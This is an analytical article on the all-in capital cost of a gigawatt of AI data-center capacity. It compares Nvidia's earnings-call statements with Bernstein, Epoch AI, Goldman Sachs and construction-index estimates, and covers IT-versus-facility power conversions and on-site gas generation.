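# The capital cost of a gigawatt of AI data-center capacity, chips included

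## What the figure counts, and what Nvidia says it is

An AI data center is a site, often a campus of several buildings, that holds specialized chips, the network that links them, and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies and analysts give the cost of building one in dollars per gigawatt of electrical capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Figures from 2025 and 2026 run from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and some are higher. Part of that range is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from people including different things in the cost.

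### Why gigawatts

Power is the part of a data center that its owner can least easily change. A developer secures a grid connection of a certain size, often years ahead, and whatever goes into the building has to run within it. A count of chips would be a poor measure by comparison, because each generation of chips draws more power and does far more work than the last. Jensen Huang, speaking as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the seller's version of this reasoning in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025): however good the chips get, the customer still has one gigawatt, so the work done per watt sets the customer's revenue. (Nvidia's fiscal years run ahead of the calendar. That call took place in November 2025.)

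As single sites grew from tens of megawatts to hundreds in 2024 and 2025, dealmakers joined engineers in measuring capacity in gigawatts. Nvidia's results release of November 2025 listed a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. That month Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang about Nvidia's "content per gigawatt", saying he had heard figures from $25 billion to $40 billion. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August 2026, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, forecast that the "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would end the year with 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

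### Two layers of cost, and what falls outside them

The all-in capital cost is the one-time cost of a working AI data center, and it has two parts. The facility cost, which the industry calls "land, power and shell", covers land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment such as transformers and switchgear. Analysts commonly put it at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The IT hardware cost covers the servers, including their AI chips, and the network that connects them. In most estimates it is much larger than the facility cost. If a gigawatt costs $40 billion all-in and the facility accounts for $12 billion, the hardware costs $28 billion, or 70% of the total.

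The layers also wear out at different speeds. In August 2026, Kress gave the example of a campus at Portsmouth where Nvidia had secured land, power and shell from SoftBank Energy, with an initial 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI to use. Kress said the site could serve for 20 years, while the hardware inside it "can be upgraded repeatedly". An all-in figure counts the building and only one set of hardware, so anyone who plans to run the site for 20 years will pay more than once for the hardware, which is the larger layer.

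Several large bills usually fall outside the figure altogether:

- On-site power, meaning generation built at the data center, such as gas turbines. The "power" in "land, power and shell" normally means the connection and the equipment that distributes electricity, and does not extend to a power plant.
- Transmission lines and other upgrades to the grid, which a utility often builds and recovers through its charges.
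- Financing, including interest on money borrowed during construction.
- Running costs: electricity, staff, repairs.

Practice varies most for on-site power. Some totals include it, and then they are not comparable with the rest until someone takes it out.

### Which gigawatt

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including the power used for cooling and the power lost as heat in the electrical equipment. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), typically 1.2 to 1.4. Operators more often publish an average PUE for the year, which is lower because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. The average is the right number for estimating an electricity bill, but capital cost depends on the peak, because the owner has to buy enough transformers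 and chillers to run the site on those days.

The conversion follows directly. One site has one total cost, but its facility power exceeds its IT power by a factor equal to the peak PUE, so

cost per facility gigawatt = cost per IT gigawatt ÷ peak PUE.

A $40 billion site with 1 gigawatt of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.25 has 1.25 gigawatts of facility power. It can correctly be priced at $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power or $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the price per facility gigawatt would be about $28.6 billion.

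The conversion also matters when adding the layers. Suppose one source puts the facility at $12 billion per facility gigawatt and another puts IT hardware at $30 billion per IT gigawatt. Adding them directly gives $42 billion, which is wrong for either kind of gigawatt because the two figures use different units. At a peak PUE of 1.25, the correct total is $36 billion per facility gigawatt ($12 billion plus $24 billion) or $45 billion per IT gigawatt ($15 billion plus $30 billion).

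### Nvidia's statements, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia makes the chips in most of these sites, and the per-gigawatt figures people repeat are very often Huang's. In August 2025, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked Huang what share Nvidia would take of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure spending that the company foresaw by the end of the decade. According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang answered that a one-gigawatt "AI factory", the company's name for an AI data center, costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and that about $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia.

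That leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for everyone else. With $15 billion, a facility layer of $10 billion to $15 billion would leave at most $5 billion for storage, other companies' network equipment and the firms that assemble Nvidia's parts into servers. With $25 billion, it would leave $10 billion to $15 billion. Later in the same call, Huang gave the figure as just $50 billion, so it was plainly a round number.

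Huang gave different figures on the November 2025 call. Arya asked what revenue per gigawatt Nvidia had assumed in its forecast of $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin hardware over 2025 and 2026. Blackwell was then Nvidia's current generation, following Hopper, and Rubin (later usually called "Vera Rubin") was the next. Huang put Nvidia's part at $20 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt for Hopper and about $30 billion for Blackwell, with Rubin "probably higher than that", but did not say which number the forecast used. Sales of $500 billion would fill 20 gigawatts of data centers at $25 billion per gigawatt, but only 12.5 gigawatts at $40 billion.

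In prepared remarks in August 2026, Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which had begun shipping that month. Huang repeated these figures and said the total for a gigawatt of data center had risen from "say, $30 billion about five years ago" to $60 billion.

| When | Speaker | All-in cost per gigawatt | Nvidia revenue per gigawatt |
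|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Huang | $50–60 billion | about $35 billion, generation not named |
| November 2025 | Huang | – | Hopper $20–25 billion; Blackwell about $30 billion; Rubin "probably higher" |
| August 2026 | Kress and Huang | $60 billion, up from about $30 billion | Hopper $18 billion; Blackwell $25 billion; Vera Rubin $40 billion |

If the $18 billion for Hopper is part of the older $30 billion total, Nvidia's share of the cost of a gigawatt rose from $18 billion to $40 billion, while everyone else's rose from $12 billion to $20 billion. The two older figures match only loosely, though, because Hopper was not yet on sale five years before August 2026. Nobody was then running close to a gigawatt of AI hardware at one site either, so the $30 billion must be scaled up from a smaller installation.

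Kress called the $40 billion a "revenue opportunity". It covers Nvidia's processors, its AI chips, several kinds of networking and the Groq LPU, a chip that produces a model's output at very high speed. Few customers will buy all of that. Huang said on the same call that he expected most data centers to consist of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, Nvidia's cabinets of 72 linked AI chips, with no Groq hardware. Three months earlier, in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he had described the Groq-based product as a niche. A typical site might therefore bring Nvidia less than $40 billion per gigawatt, though not necessarily much less, because a customer who skips the Groq racks has power left over for more Vera Rubin ones. Nvidia did not break down the $40 billion.

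Kress said a single generation of hardware at the 4.25-gigawatt Portsmouth site could amount to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's AI chips. That is about 350,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for everything around it. At $40 billion per gigawatt, each chip comes to roughly $113,000, including the processors and networking that go with it.

### The $35 billion and the $25 billion

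Huang's $35 billion figure dates from August 2025, when Nvidia was selling mostly Blackwell. Three months later he put Blackwell at about $30 billion, and by August 2026 Kress put it at $25 billion. The Hopper figure also fell, from $20–25 billion to $18 billion. A change in price can hardly explain the Hopper decrease, since most Hopper sales had already happened.

Huang was most likely thinking ahead to Rubin when he gave the $35 billion figure. Reitzes had asked about the end of the decade, and right after giving the figure Huang spoke of the six types of chip that go into "a Rubin AI supercomputer". The figure also falls between the $30 billion that Huang soon gave for Blackwell and the $40 billion that Kress eventually gave for Vera Rubin. But Huang attached "plus or minus" to the number, so it could also be the Blackwell figure, rounded up generously.

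The Blackwell and Hopper figures fell between November 2025 and August 2026, which looking ahead to Rubin does not explain. The unit may have changed. Dividing Blackwell's $30 billion per IT gigawatt by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives $25 billion per facility gigawatt. The same division turns Hopper's $20–25 billion into about $17–21 billion, a range that includes the later $18 billion figure. If the unit did change, Vera Rubin's $40 billion is also per facility gigawatt and would be $48 billion per IT gigawatt. This is a guess. Any two numbers a fifth apart would fit it, and neither Huang nor Kress mentioned a new unit when giving the figures.

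There may be a simpler explanation. In both 2025 calls Huang was answering analysts on the spot, and he hedged with "probably" and "plus or minus". The 2026 series came from the chief financial officer's prepared text, so someone had presumably worked it out, and it deserves more weight. It also suits Nvidia's story better, because Kress offered it as proof that the company was taking a growing share of data-center spending, and low figures for old products make that growth look steeper. Vera Rubin's $40 billion is 60% above a Blackwell figure of $25 billion, but only a third above one of $30 billion.

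### "Soon" $80 billion to $100 billion

A higher figure comes from Nvidia's keynote at its GTC Taipei conference in May 2026. The available text is an excerpt, *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*, on CEOInterviews, a website of executives' remarks, and it appears to have been transcribed by speech-recognition software. In the excerpt, a gigawatt-scale site "is at 5060 billion dollars and soon it will be 80 hundred billion dollars". The remarks probably mean that such sites once cost $20–30 billion, now cost $50–60 billion, and will soon cost $80–100 billion.

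The page credits the remark to Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, but that is probably a mistake. Huang usually gives the company's keynotes, and other lines the page attributes to the same speech are recognizably his. One of them is "Compute is revenues", which he said word for word on the earnings call that month. Until someone checks the recording, it is safest to credit the remark to Nvidia rather than to either man.

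The speaker gave no date for this forecast beyond "soon" and didn't tie the number to a particular product. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Nvidia's next two generations as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and the speaker could have meant either. Three months after the keynote, Huang still put the current figure at $60 billion.

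In August 2026 Kress warned that memory costs had risen more than Nvidia expected and that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. In November Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that fiscal year. The August figures appear to be the company's latest per gigawatt, and higher prices would raise them even if the hardware in the racks stayed the same. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Vera Rubin's first $20 billion of sales is enough for half a gigawatt.

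### How much weight the statements bear

Nvidia knows what it charges, and its executives face legal consequences if they mislead investors about revenue. Both are reasons to take the $25 billion and $40 billion figures seriously. But a third of the $60 billion figure is what other companies charge. Nvidia knows something about those charges because it now helps to secure sites as well as selling equipment for them, but its executives gave no breakdown that an outsider could check against a contractor's invoice.

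Nvidia also gains from a large total. In August 2025 Huang argued that raising the efficiency of a $50 billion site by tens of percent is worth $10 billion to $20 billion, so good networking, which Nvidia sells, is effectively free. A year later Nvidia cited the $60 billion figure as a reason to buy hardware that can run any kind of model, and in the Taipei keynote it cited the $100 billion figure as a reason to buy something that works the first time. A larger total also makes the price of any one Nvidia product look smaller. Investors take a high revenue per gigawatt as a promise of similar revenue from every announced site. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but if they are, they are more likely to be too high than too low.

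Neither Huang nor Kress said whether a gigawatt meant IT power or facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.25, Huang's $60 billion is $48 billion per facility gigawatt if he meant IT power, and $75 billion per IT gigawatt if he meant facility power.

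## Estimates built up from the price of the parts

Analysts who want a figure that does not come from Nvidia add up the price of the equipment. They work out how much of a site's power reaches the racks, divide by the power one rack draws, multiply by the price of a rack, and add the facility cost:

cost per gigawatt = (power available to racks ÷ power per rack) × price per rack + facility cost.

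Hardware cost per gigawatt depends as much on a rack's power draw as on its price. If a new rack costs twice as much as the old one and also draws twice the power, half as many fit in a gigawatt, and the total hardware cost stays the same. Buyers rarely publish what they pay for a rack, so analysts have to estimate that too, mostly from component prices and talks with suppliers.

### Bernstein's gigawatt of Vera Rubin

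Stacy Rasgon and colleagues at Bernstein, a Wall Street research firm, published a much-quoted estimate on June 8, 2026. Bu (卜) summarized it in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 220 kilowatts, and Bernstein assumed that racks take about 78% of the site's power, so a gigawatt site holds about 3,557 racks. At $9.1 million each, the racks cost $32.3 billion, and $15 billion of facility cost brings the total to $47.3 billion. Bernstein's total for Blackwell was $40.5 billion.

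The 78% combines two assumptions reported in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), an account of a later Bernstein report by the Chinese portal East Money (东方财富网). Bernstein assumed a PUE of 1.15 and that racks take 90% of IT power, with the rest going to other IT equipment. Dividing 0.9 by 1.15 gives 78.3%. The calculation starts from the power of the whole site, so the $47.3 billion is per facility gigawatt, equivalent to $54.4 billion per IT gigawatt.

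A PUE of 1.15 is low for a peak figure and looks more like a yearly average. At a peak PUE of 1.3, only about 3,150 racks would fit, and the June total would fall to $43.6 billion per facility gigawatt.

Later in June, Liu Yang-wei, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, also put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at $47 billion. But Dong (董) reported in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* that Liu was citing data from elsewhere. His figures included 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The rack count matches Bernstein's exactly, so he was almost certainly repeating Bernstein's estimate, and this does not count as a second one.

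The higher price buys more computing power. A Vera Rubin rack performs 2,520 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second) in an 8-bit number format, 3.5 times as many as a Blackwell rack's 720. It also draws more electricity, so fewer racks fit in a gigawatt. Bernstein's totals imply that a Blackwell rack draws 132 kilowatts, so about 5,930 fit in a gigawatt. Vera Rubin therefore provides 2.1 times as much computing power per gigawatt as Blackwell, and 1.8 times as much per dollar at June prices.

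### What is in the rack, and what memory does to its price

In October 2026 Bernstein cut its estimate of the rack price to $7.52 million and its estimate of the total cost of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity from $47 billion to $39.5 billion.

| Part of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 AI chips, at $55,000 each | $3.96 million | $3.96 million |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM4) | $1.09 million | $0.70 million |
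| Memory for the processors | $0.80 million | $0.89 million |
| Flash storage | $1.28 million | $0.22 million |
| Networking | $1.27 million | $1.17 million |
| Cooling | $0.16 million | $0.10 million |
| Whole rack, including smaller items | $9.1 million | $7.52 million |

High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside each AI chip and feeds it data. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 20.7 terabytes of it per rack, along with 54 terabytes of memory for the processors, so only the price is in dispute. In June HBM4 sold for about $16.60 per gigabyte. Zafar reported in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expected the price to reach about $53 by 2027, when Vera Rubin would be shipping in volume, and expected Nvidia to pass the cost on. That increase would raise the cost of the HBM4 in a rack from about $340,000 to $1.09 million, adding $2.7 billion to the estimate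 for a gigawatt.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley had a lower estimate. It included $2.0 million of memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Bernstein argued in June that quotes of around $8 million relied on outdated memory prices. Four months later, Bernstein's own estimate was below Morgan Stanley's.

Bernstein had become less confident that memory makers would earn as much on HBM as on ordinary memory. It lowered its assumed HBM4 price from $48 per gigabyte to $30.60, both before Nvidia's markup of about 10%. Even the lower figure is nearly double the June market price, which is consistent with Nvidia's warning in August that memory was costing more than it had expected. Bernstein raised its assumed price for the processors' memory, however.

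About two-thirds of the cut in the rack price came from storage. Flash prices had hardly changed since June, but Bernstein now assumes 576 terabytes of flash inside the rack instead of 2.2 petabytes, and it no longer counts another 1.2 petabytes of external storage. At Bernstein's June price of 37 cents per gigabyte, a customer who needs the external storage would still pay about $440,000 per rack for it, or $1.6 billion per gigawatt. Including it, as the June estimate did, would bring the October total to about $41 billion.

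Bernstein also lowered its estimate of the facility cost from $15 billion to $12.7 billion: $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for electrical equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical work. This reduction accounts for $2.3 billion of the $7.8 billion drop in the total. The reasons that East Money lists explain the cheaper rack but not the lower facility cost.

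### Three Bernstein figures for Blackwell

Bernstein has priced a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity at $35 billion, $40.5 billion and $36.5 billion within a year. Investing.com reported the first figure in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), with a breakdown of $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure per GB200 NVL72 rack, the first version of the Blackwell rack. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks. The June 2026 figures imply the same number, so Bernstein had not changed its power assumptions. The infrastructure comes to about $15 billion, also unchanged.

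The increase to $40.5 billion must therefore have come from the rack, whose implied price rose from $3.4 million to about $4.3 million. Storage probably explains most of that rise. In 2025 Bernstein allowed about $20,000 for the two petabytes of storage in a typical rack. At 37 cents per gigabyte, two petabytes cost $740,000. Flash prices had by then risen about elevenfold from their April 2023 low, and the 2025 allowance was very low to begin with. In October 2026 Bernstein put the GB200 rack at $4.13 million, and the lower facility cost accounted for the rest of the difference.

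In 2025 Rasgon put the distance between $35 billion and Huang's $50–60 billion down to Nvidia probably looking ahead to later, more expensive generations.

### Google's, AMD's and OpenAI's chips

Using cheaper chips does not necessarily lower the cost of a gigawatt. Bernstein's October report puts a system of 64 of Google's TPU v7 chips at $2.69 million, 36% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. But the system also draws 36% as much power, about 80 kilowatts, so a gigawatt holds 9,783 such systems. The hardware comes to $26.3 billion per facility gigawatt, against $26.8 billion for Vera Rubin.

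AMD's Helios rack costs about as much as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. Bernstein puts AMD's chip at $35,000 before memory, $20,000 less than Nvidia's, but the rack has more memory and networking, which bring its price to $7.33 million. A gigawatt of Helios capacity costs $35.7 billion all-in, less than a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, mainly because fewer racks fit within a gigawatt. The totals imply that each Helios rack draws about 250 kilowatts.

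A gigawatt built with OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, has the lowest estimated cost, at $34.6 billion. OpenAI links more chips directly and keeps more data in their memory, so it needs less conventional networking between systems and less storage. In 2025 Bernstein thought racks of custom chips would cut the all-in cost by about 19%. In its October figures, the saving against Vera Rubin is 12% for Jalapeno and 1% for the TPU. Bernstein warns that these numbers could change a lot, because Google and OpenAI disclose less about their systems than Nvidia does. The totals also don't account for how much computing each gigawatt delivers.

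Morgan Stanley has also estimated the price of TPU systems. In August 2026, it raised the price it assumes Google charges from $20 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt, and Google's assumed gross margin from 20% to 30%, according to 金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张!* (2026). The new price is close to Bernstein's hardware figure, but it is the price to an outside customer. At a 30% margin, the systems cost Google about $19 billion per gigawatt. If Morgan Stanley is right, a site Google builds for its own use costs several billion dollars per gigawatt less than Bernstein's model estimates.

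Bernstein's comparison leaves out Amazon's Trainium chips.

### A 200-megawatt campus

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a draft for the Brookings Institution's economics journal, the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a campus with 200 megawatts of facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus has 166.7 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 1,170 racks of the GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell model, at 142 kilowatts each. In this estimate, the IT equipment costs $5.6 billion, the facility $2.2 billion, and additional power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections, $0.4 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per facility gigawatt and about $49 billion per IT gigawatt.

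This is weaker evidence on hardware prices than it looks. Van Nieuwerburgh had the same three amounts in a March 2026 draft, but calculated the $5.6 billion as $40 million per megawatt on 70% of the campus's capacity. That draft treated the campus as equivalent to roughly 2,000 racks. By September the count had fallen to 1,170, but the IT cost was still $5.6 billion, so the new inputs were probably chosen to fit the old total. They also assign all the IT power to the racks. Reserving 10% for other equipment, as Bernstein does, would lower the cost of a gigawatt by about $2.3 billion.

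### Epoch AI's flat rate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, needs a cost figure it can apply to hundreds of buildings, often without knowing what is inside them. Its *Methodology* uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking ("compute") and $12 billion for construction, including land and utility works. The total is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. It ranges from about $27 billion to $32 billion because Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

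In a related model of yearly costs, Epoch AI takes the price of GB200 racks and their network from public estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and building costs from a construction price survey. Epoch assumes that all power comes from the grid.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher figure, $44 billion, but this was per gigawatt of "server power". It included $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Servers use only part of a site's IT power, and Epoch's ratio of IT power to server power is 1.14. Dividing by that ratio gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26.3 billion for IT hardware and $12.3 billion for everything else. All three results are close to Epoch's current figures, as expected if Epoch changed the unit and little else. Such a change would not affect the cost per facility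 gigawatt, which a newsletter from Epoch AI (2025) that month put at $29 billion, also close to the current figure.

Epoch does not appear to have announced the change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) has entries up to April 2026 that correct individual sites, but none about the cost model. Epoch did replace older hardware with GB200 racks and update some prices in its yearly model, which could also explain the lower figures, but it would be quite a coincidence if new prices had lowered both layers by almost exactly the ratio of the two units.

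### The estimates on one basis

Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) assumes $80,500 and 3,000 watts per Vera Rubin chip, including its share of the server, and $15 million per megawatt for the data center. It uses these figures to project total spending and does not give a cost per gigawatt. If the chip and data-center figures both refer to IT power, they add up to $41.8 billion per IT gigawatt, before another $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply.

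The table converts each estimate using its own PUE: 1.15 for Bernstein, 1.2 for Van Nieuwerburgh and for Lee and Greenbaum, and about 1.27 for Epoch (the ratio of its two published totals). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Estimate | Hardware | IT hardware + facility, per facility GW | All-in, per facility GW | All-in, per IT GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, November 2025 | GB200 | 20 + 15 | 35 | 40 |
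| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | 25.5 + 15 | 40.5 | 47 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | 32.3 + 15 | 47.3 | 54 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | GB200 | 24.5 + 12 | 36.5 | 42 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | Vera Rubin | 26.8 + 12.7 | 39.5 | 45 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | Google TPU v7 | 26.3 + 12.7 | 39 | 45 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | GB300 | 28 + 13 | 41 | 49 |
| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | Vera Rubin | 22.4 + 12.5 | 35 | 42 |
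| Epoch AI, current | any | 20.5 + 9.5 | 30 | 38 |

For GB200 hardware, Bernstein's latest estimate is 22% higher than Epoch's per gigawatt of facility power. The gap narrows to about 10% per gigawatt of IT power, because Bernstein assumes that less power goes to cooling and losses. On-site generation may explain some of the remaining gap. Bernstein's 2025 breakdown attributed about 6% of the total, or $2.1 billion, to generators and turbines, while Epoch assumes that the site runs on grid power.

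### Does each generation cost more per watt?

The larger disagreement is over whether the cost per watt is rising. Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every site, regardless of chip or year, on the grounds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. But according to Nvidia's August 2026 figures, its revenue per gigawatt rises 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin.

Epoch's own site estimates cannot settle this, because Epoch multiplied each site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt and did not use invoices. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with Nvidia chips, costs $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts. Anthropic's at Lake Mariner, with Google TPUs, costs $8.0 billion for 210 megawatts, and Huawei's at Horinger, China, with its own chips, costs $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, costs $39.3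 billion for 1,037 megawatts.

Bernstein's figures are a better test, and in October they moved closer to Epoch's position. In June they implied that rack hardware cost about $33 per watt for Blackwell and $41 for Vera Rubin, an increase of 27%. The October prices give $31 and $34, an increase of 9%. As a rough check, SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported that early Vera Rubin samples delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 and 5 times the performance per dollar. The ratio implies that a megawatt of Vera Rubin costs about 8% more. The dollar figure probably includes running costs, so the match with Bernstein is looser than it looks, but the result is still hard to reconcile with an increase of 60%.

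So a flat rate is roughly right for the step from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, but it misses price changes within a generation, which have lately been larger. Bernstein's price for the same GB200 rack rose 21% between November 2025 and October 2026.

Nvidia's 60% increase is harder to explain. For Blackwell, Bernstein's estimate of $24.5 billion for hardware nearly matches the $25 billion that Kress gave. For Vera Rubin, Bernstein estimates $26.8 billion, while Kress gave $40 billion. Confusing IT power with facility power would not explain this gap, because it would shift the figures for both generations by about the same proportion. Nvidia may be charging more for a rack than Bernstein estimates, or the $40 billion may include substantial equipment outside the NVL72 racks, such as the Groq hardware that Huang does not expect most sites to buy.

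A third possibility is that a gigawatt supports more racks than Bernstein assumes. Kress's figures for the Portsmouth site imply about 350,000 chips per gigawatt, against Bernstein's 256,000. If those are Vera Rubin chips, they would fill about 4,900 racks, which at 220 kilowatts each would draw more than a gigawatt before any cooling, so they would fit only if the racks ran well below that level. Operators might choose this because a site short of power can gain more from extra chips than it loses by slowing each one down. At Bernstein's price, 4,900 racks would cost about $37 billion, which would close most of the gap with Nvidia's estimate. Measuring what Vera Rubin racks draw in a working data center would show which count is closer.

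## What buildings, power plants and announced deals have cost

The facility cost is easier to check than the price of a rack, because consultants publish contractors' prices from hundreds of projects. Power plant costs are harder to check, and the totals companies announce for whole deals are harder still, because they often include much more than construction.

### Construction prices

The consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes a yearly index of data-center construction costs in dollars per watt of IT power, where $1 per watt equals $1 billion per gigawatt. In the 2025 edition, *Data centre construction cost trends*, US prices ran from $9.5 per watt in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $13.3 in Silicon Valley, with Atlanta, Phoenix and Columbus all just under $10. The 2026 edition puts Silicon Valley at $15.01, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive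 for data centre builds*. That 13% rise matches the US average that International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reported from the new index. If Charlotte's price also rose 13%, the US range is now about $10.7 billion to $15 billion per IT gigawatt.

Turner & Townsend's 2025 methodology excludes land, utility works, site works, professional fees, the client's own costs and IT equipment from these prices. The index is also based on an air-cooled building of 30 to 50 megawatts (60 in the 2026 edition), while a gigawatt AI campus is far larger and normally uses liquid cooling. Turner & Townsend expects large campuses to bring economies of scale, and AI sites can sometimes use less backup equipment than cloud sites, but the firm does not quantify either saving.

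A broader estimate, from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide, puts a new site in the US or Canada at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt without chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. It includes land (7% of the cost), sitework and a 16% allowance for contingencies. The top of the range probably matters little for the largest AI sites. Silicon Valley, Chicago and New York are among the most expensive markets, while Texas, where OpenAI's Abilene campus stands, is among the cheapest.

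The two firms roughly agree on how fast prices are rising. Cushman & Wakefield found an increase of 21% per megawatt since late 2024. Turner & Townsend's figures are 5.5% worldwide for 2025 and 13% in the US for 2026, which compound to 19%. Electrical equipment accounts for much of the increase. Between December 2021 and early 2026, the price of switchgear rose 60% and that of transformers 29%. Some transformers now take 68 to 113 weeks to arrive. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) adds that land with a power supply has become much more expensive than land without one.

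Two other figures may not be independent confirmation. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding builds, but CBRE, another property firm, owns most of Turner & Townsend and may be using its data. Epoch AI's $12 billion per IT gigawatt for construction is also well within the index's range, but Epoch takes the building costs in its yearly model from a construction price survey. If that survey is Turner & Townsend's, the agreement adds little evidence.

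### Where the construction money goes

Turner & Townsend found that liquid-cooled data centers in the US cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones with similar IT power. JLL (2025), a property firm with its own price survey, puts the premium at 10%. The table's last column applies Turner & Townsend's shares to a facility costing $12 billion per IT gigawatt.

| Part | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Liquid-cooled, at $12 billion |
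|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, including equipment | 54% | 48% | $5.8 billion |
| Mechanical (mostly cooling), including equipment | 22% | 33% | $4.0 billion |
| Shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% | $1.1 billion |
| Contractor's fees and site overheads | 10% | 10% | $1.2 billion |

Dense racks need more cooling equipment but a smaller building. If a liquid-cooled site costs 8.5% more in total, the cost shares imply that its mechanical systems cost about 60% more per watt and its shell about 30% less.

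Bernstein's October 2026 estimate attributes $4.5 billion of its $12.7 billion total, or 35%, to land and buildings, while Turner & Townsend's split attributes 9% to the shell. If Cushman & Wakefield's 7% for land is typical, land explains only part of the difference. Bernstein may have included sitework, fees and contingencies under buildings. The totals are close enough to use, but combining one source's figure for buildings with another's for electrical equipment would be a mistake.

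Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana allows a single-project check on facility costs, because Meta financed the buildings separately from the chips. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop the campus for about $27 billion, covering buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The capacity is a little over 2 gigawatts, so the budget is about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to both Bernstein's and Epoch's figures. The final cost may differ.

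The $27 billion excludes the cost of the power plants, which appears in the accounts of the utility, Entergy. Entergy planned three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts to supply Hyperion, at an estimated $3.2 billion, or roughly $1,400 per kilowatt.

### Power built on site

Builders put up their own power plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In Turner & Townsend's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said a utility connection typically takes one to two years, and 32% reported waits of more than two years, according to Technical Review Middle East. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia. It gives construction times of one to two years for a large data center and four to eight years for a new transmission line.

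Most on-site plants burn natural gas, and the choice of machine depends largely on what a builder can get:

- Large gas turbines, the kind utilities use, are the most efficient, especially when a second turbine runs on steam made from the exhaust heat. They also have long waiting lists.
- Small turbines, many of them derived from jet engines, and piston engines burn more fuel or need more maintenance per unit of electricity, but a site can install them in stages.
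- Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They come in small modules and produce little local air pollution.

Unit size also affects how much spare capacity a site needs. A site that supplies a 1-gigawatt load with 500-megawatt turbines needs three of them, 1.5 gigawatts in all, to keep running when one fails. Twenty-six 50-megawatt machines, 1.3 gigawatts in all, would cover the same load with six out of service.

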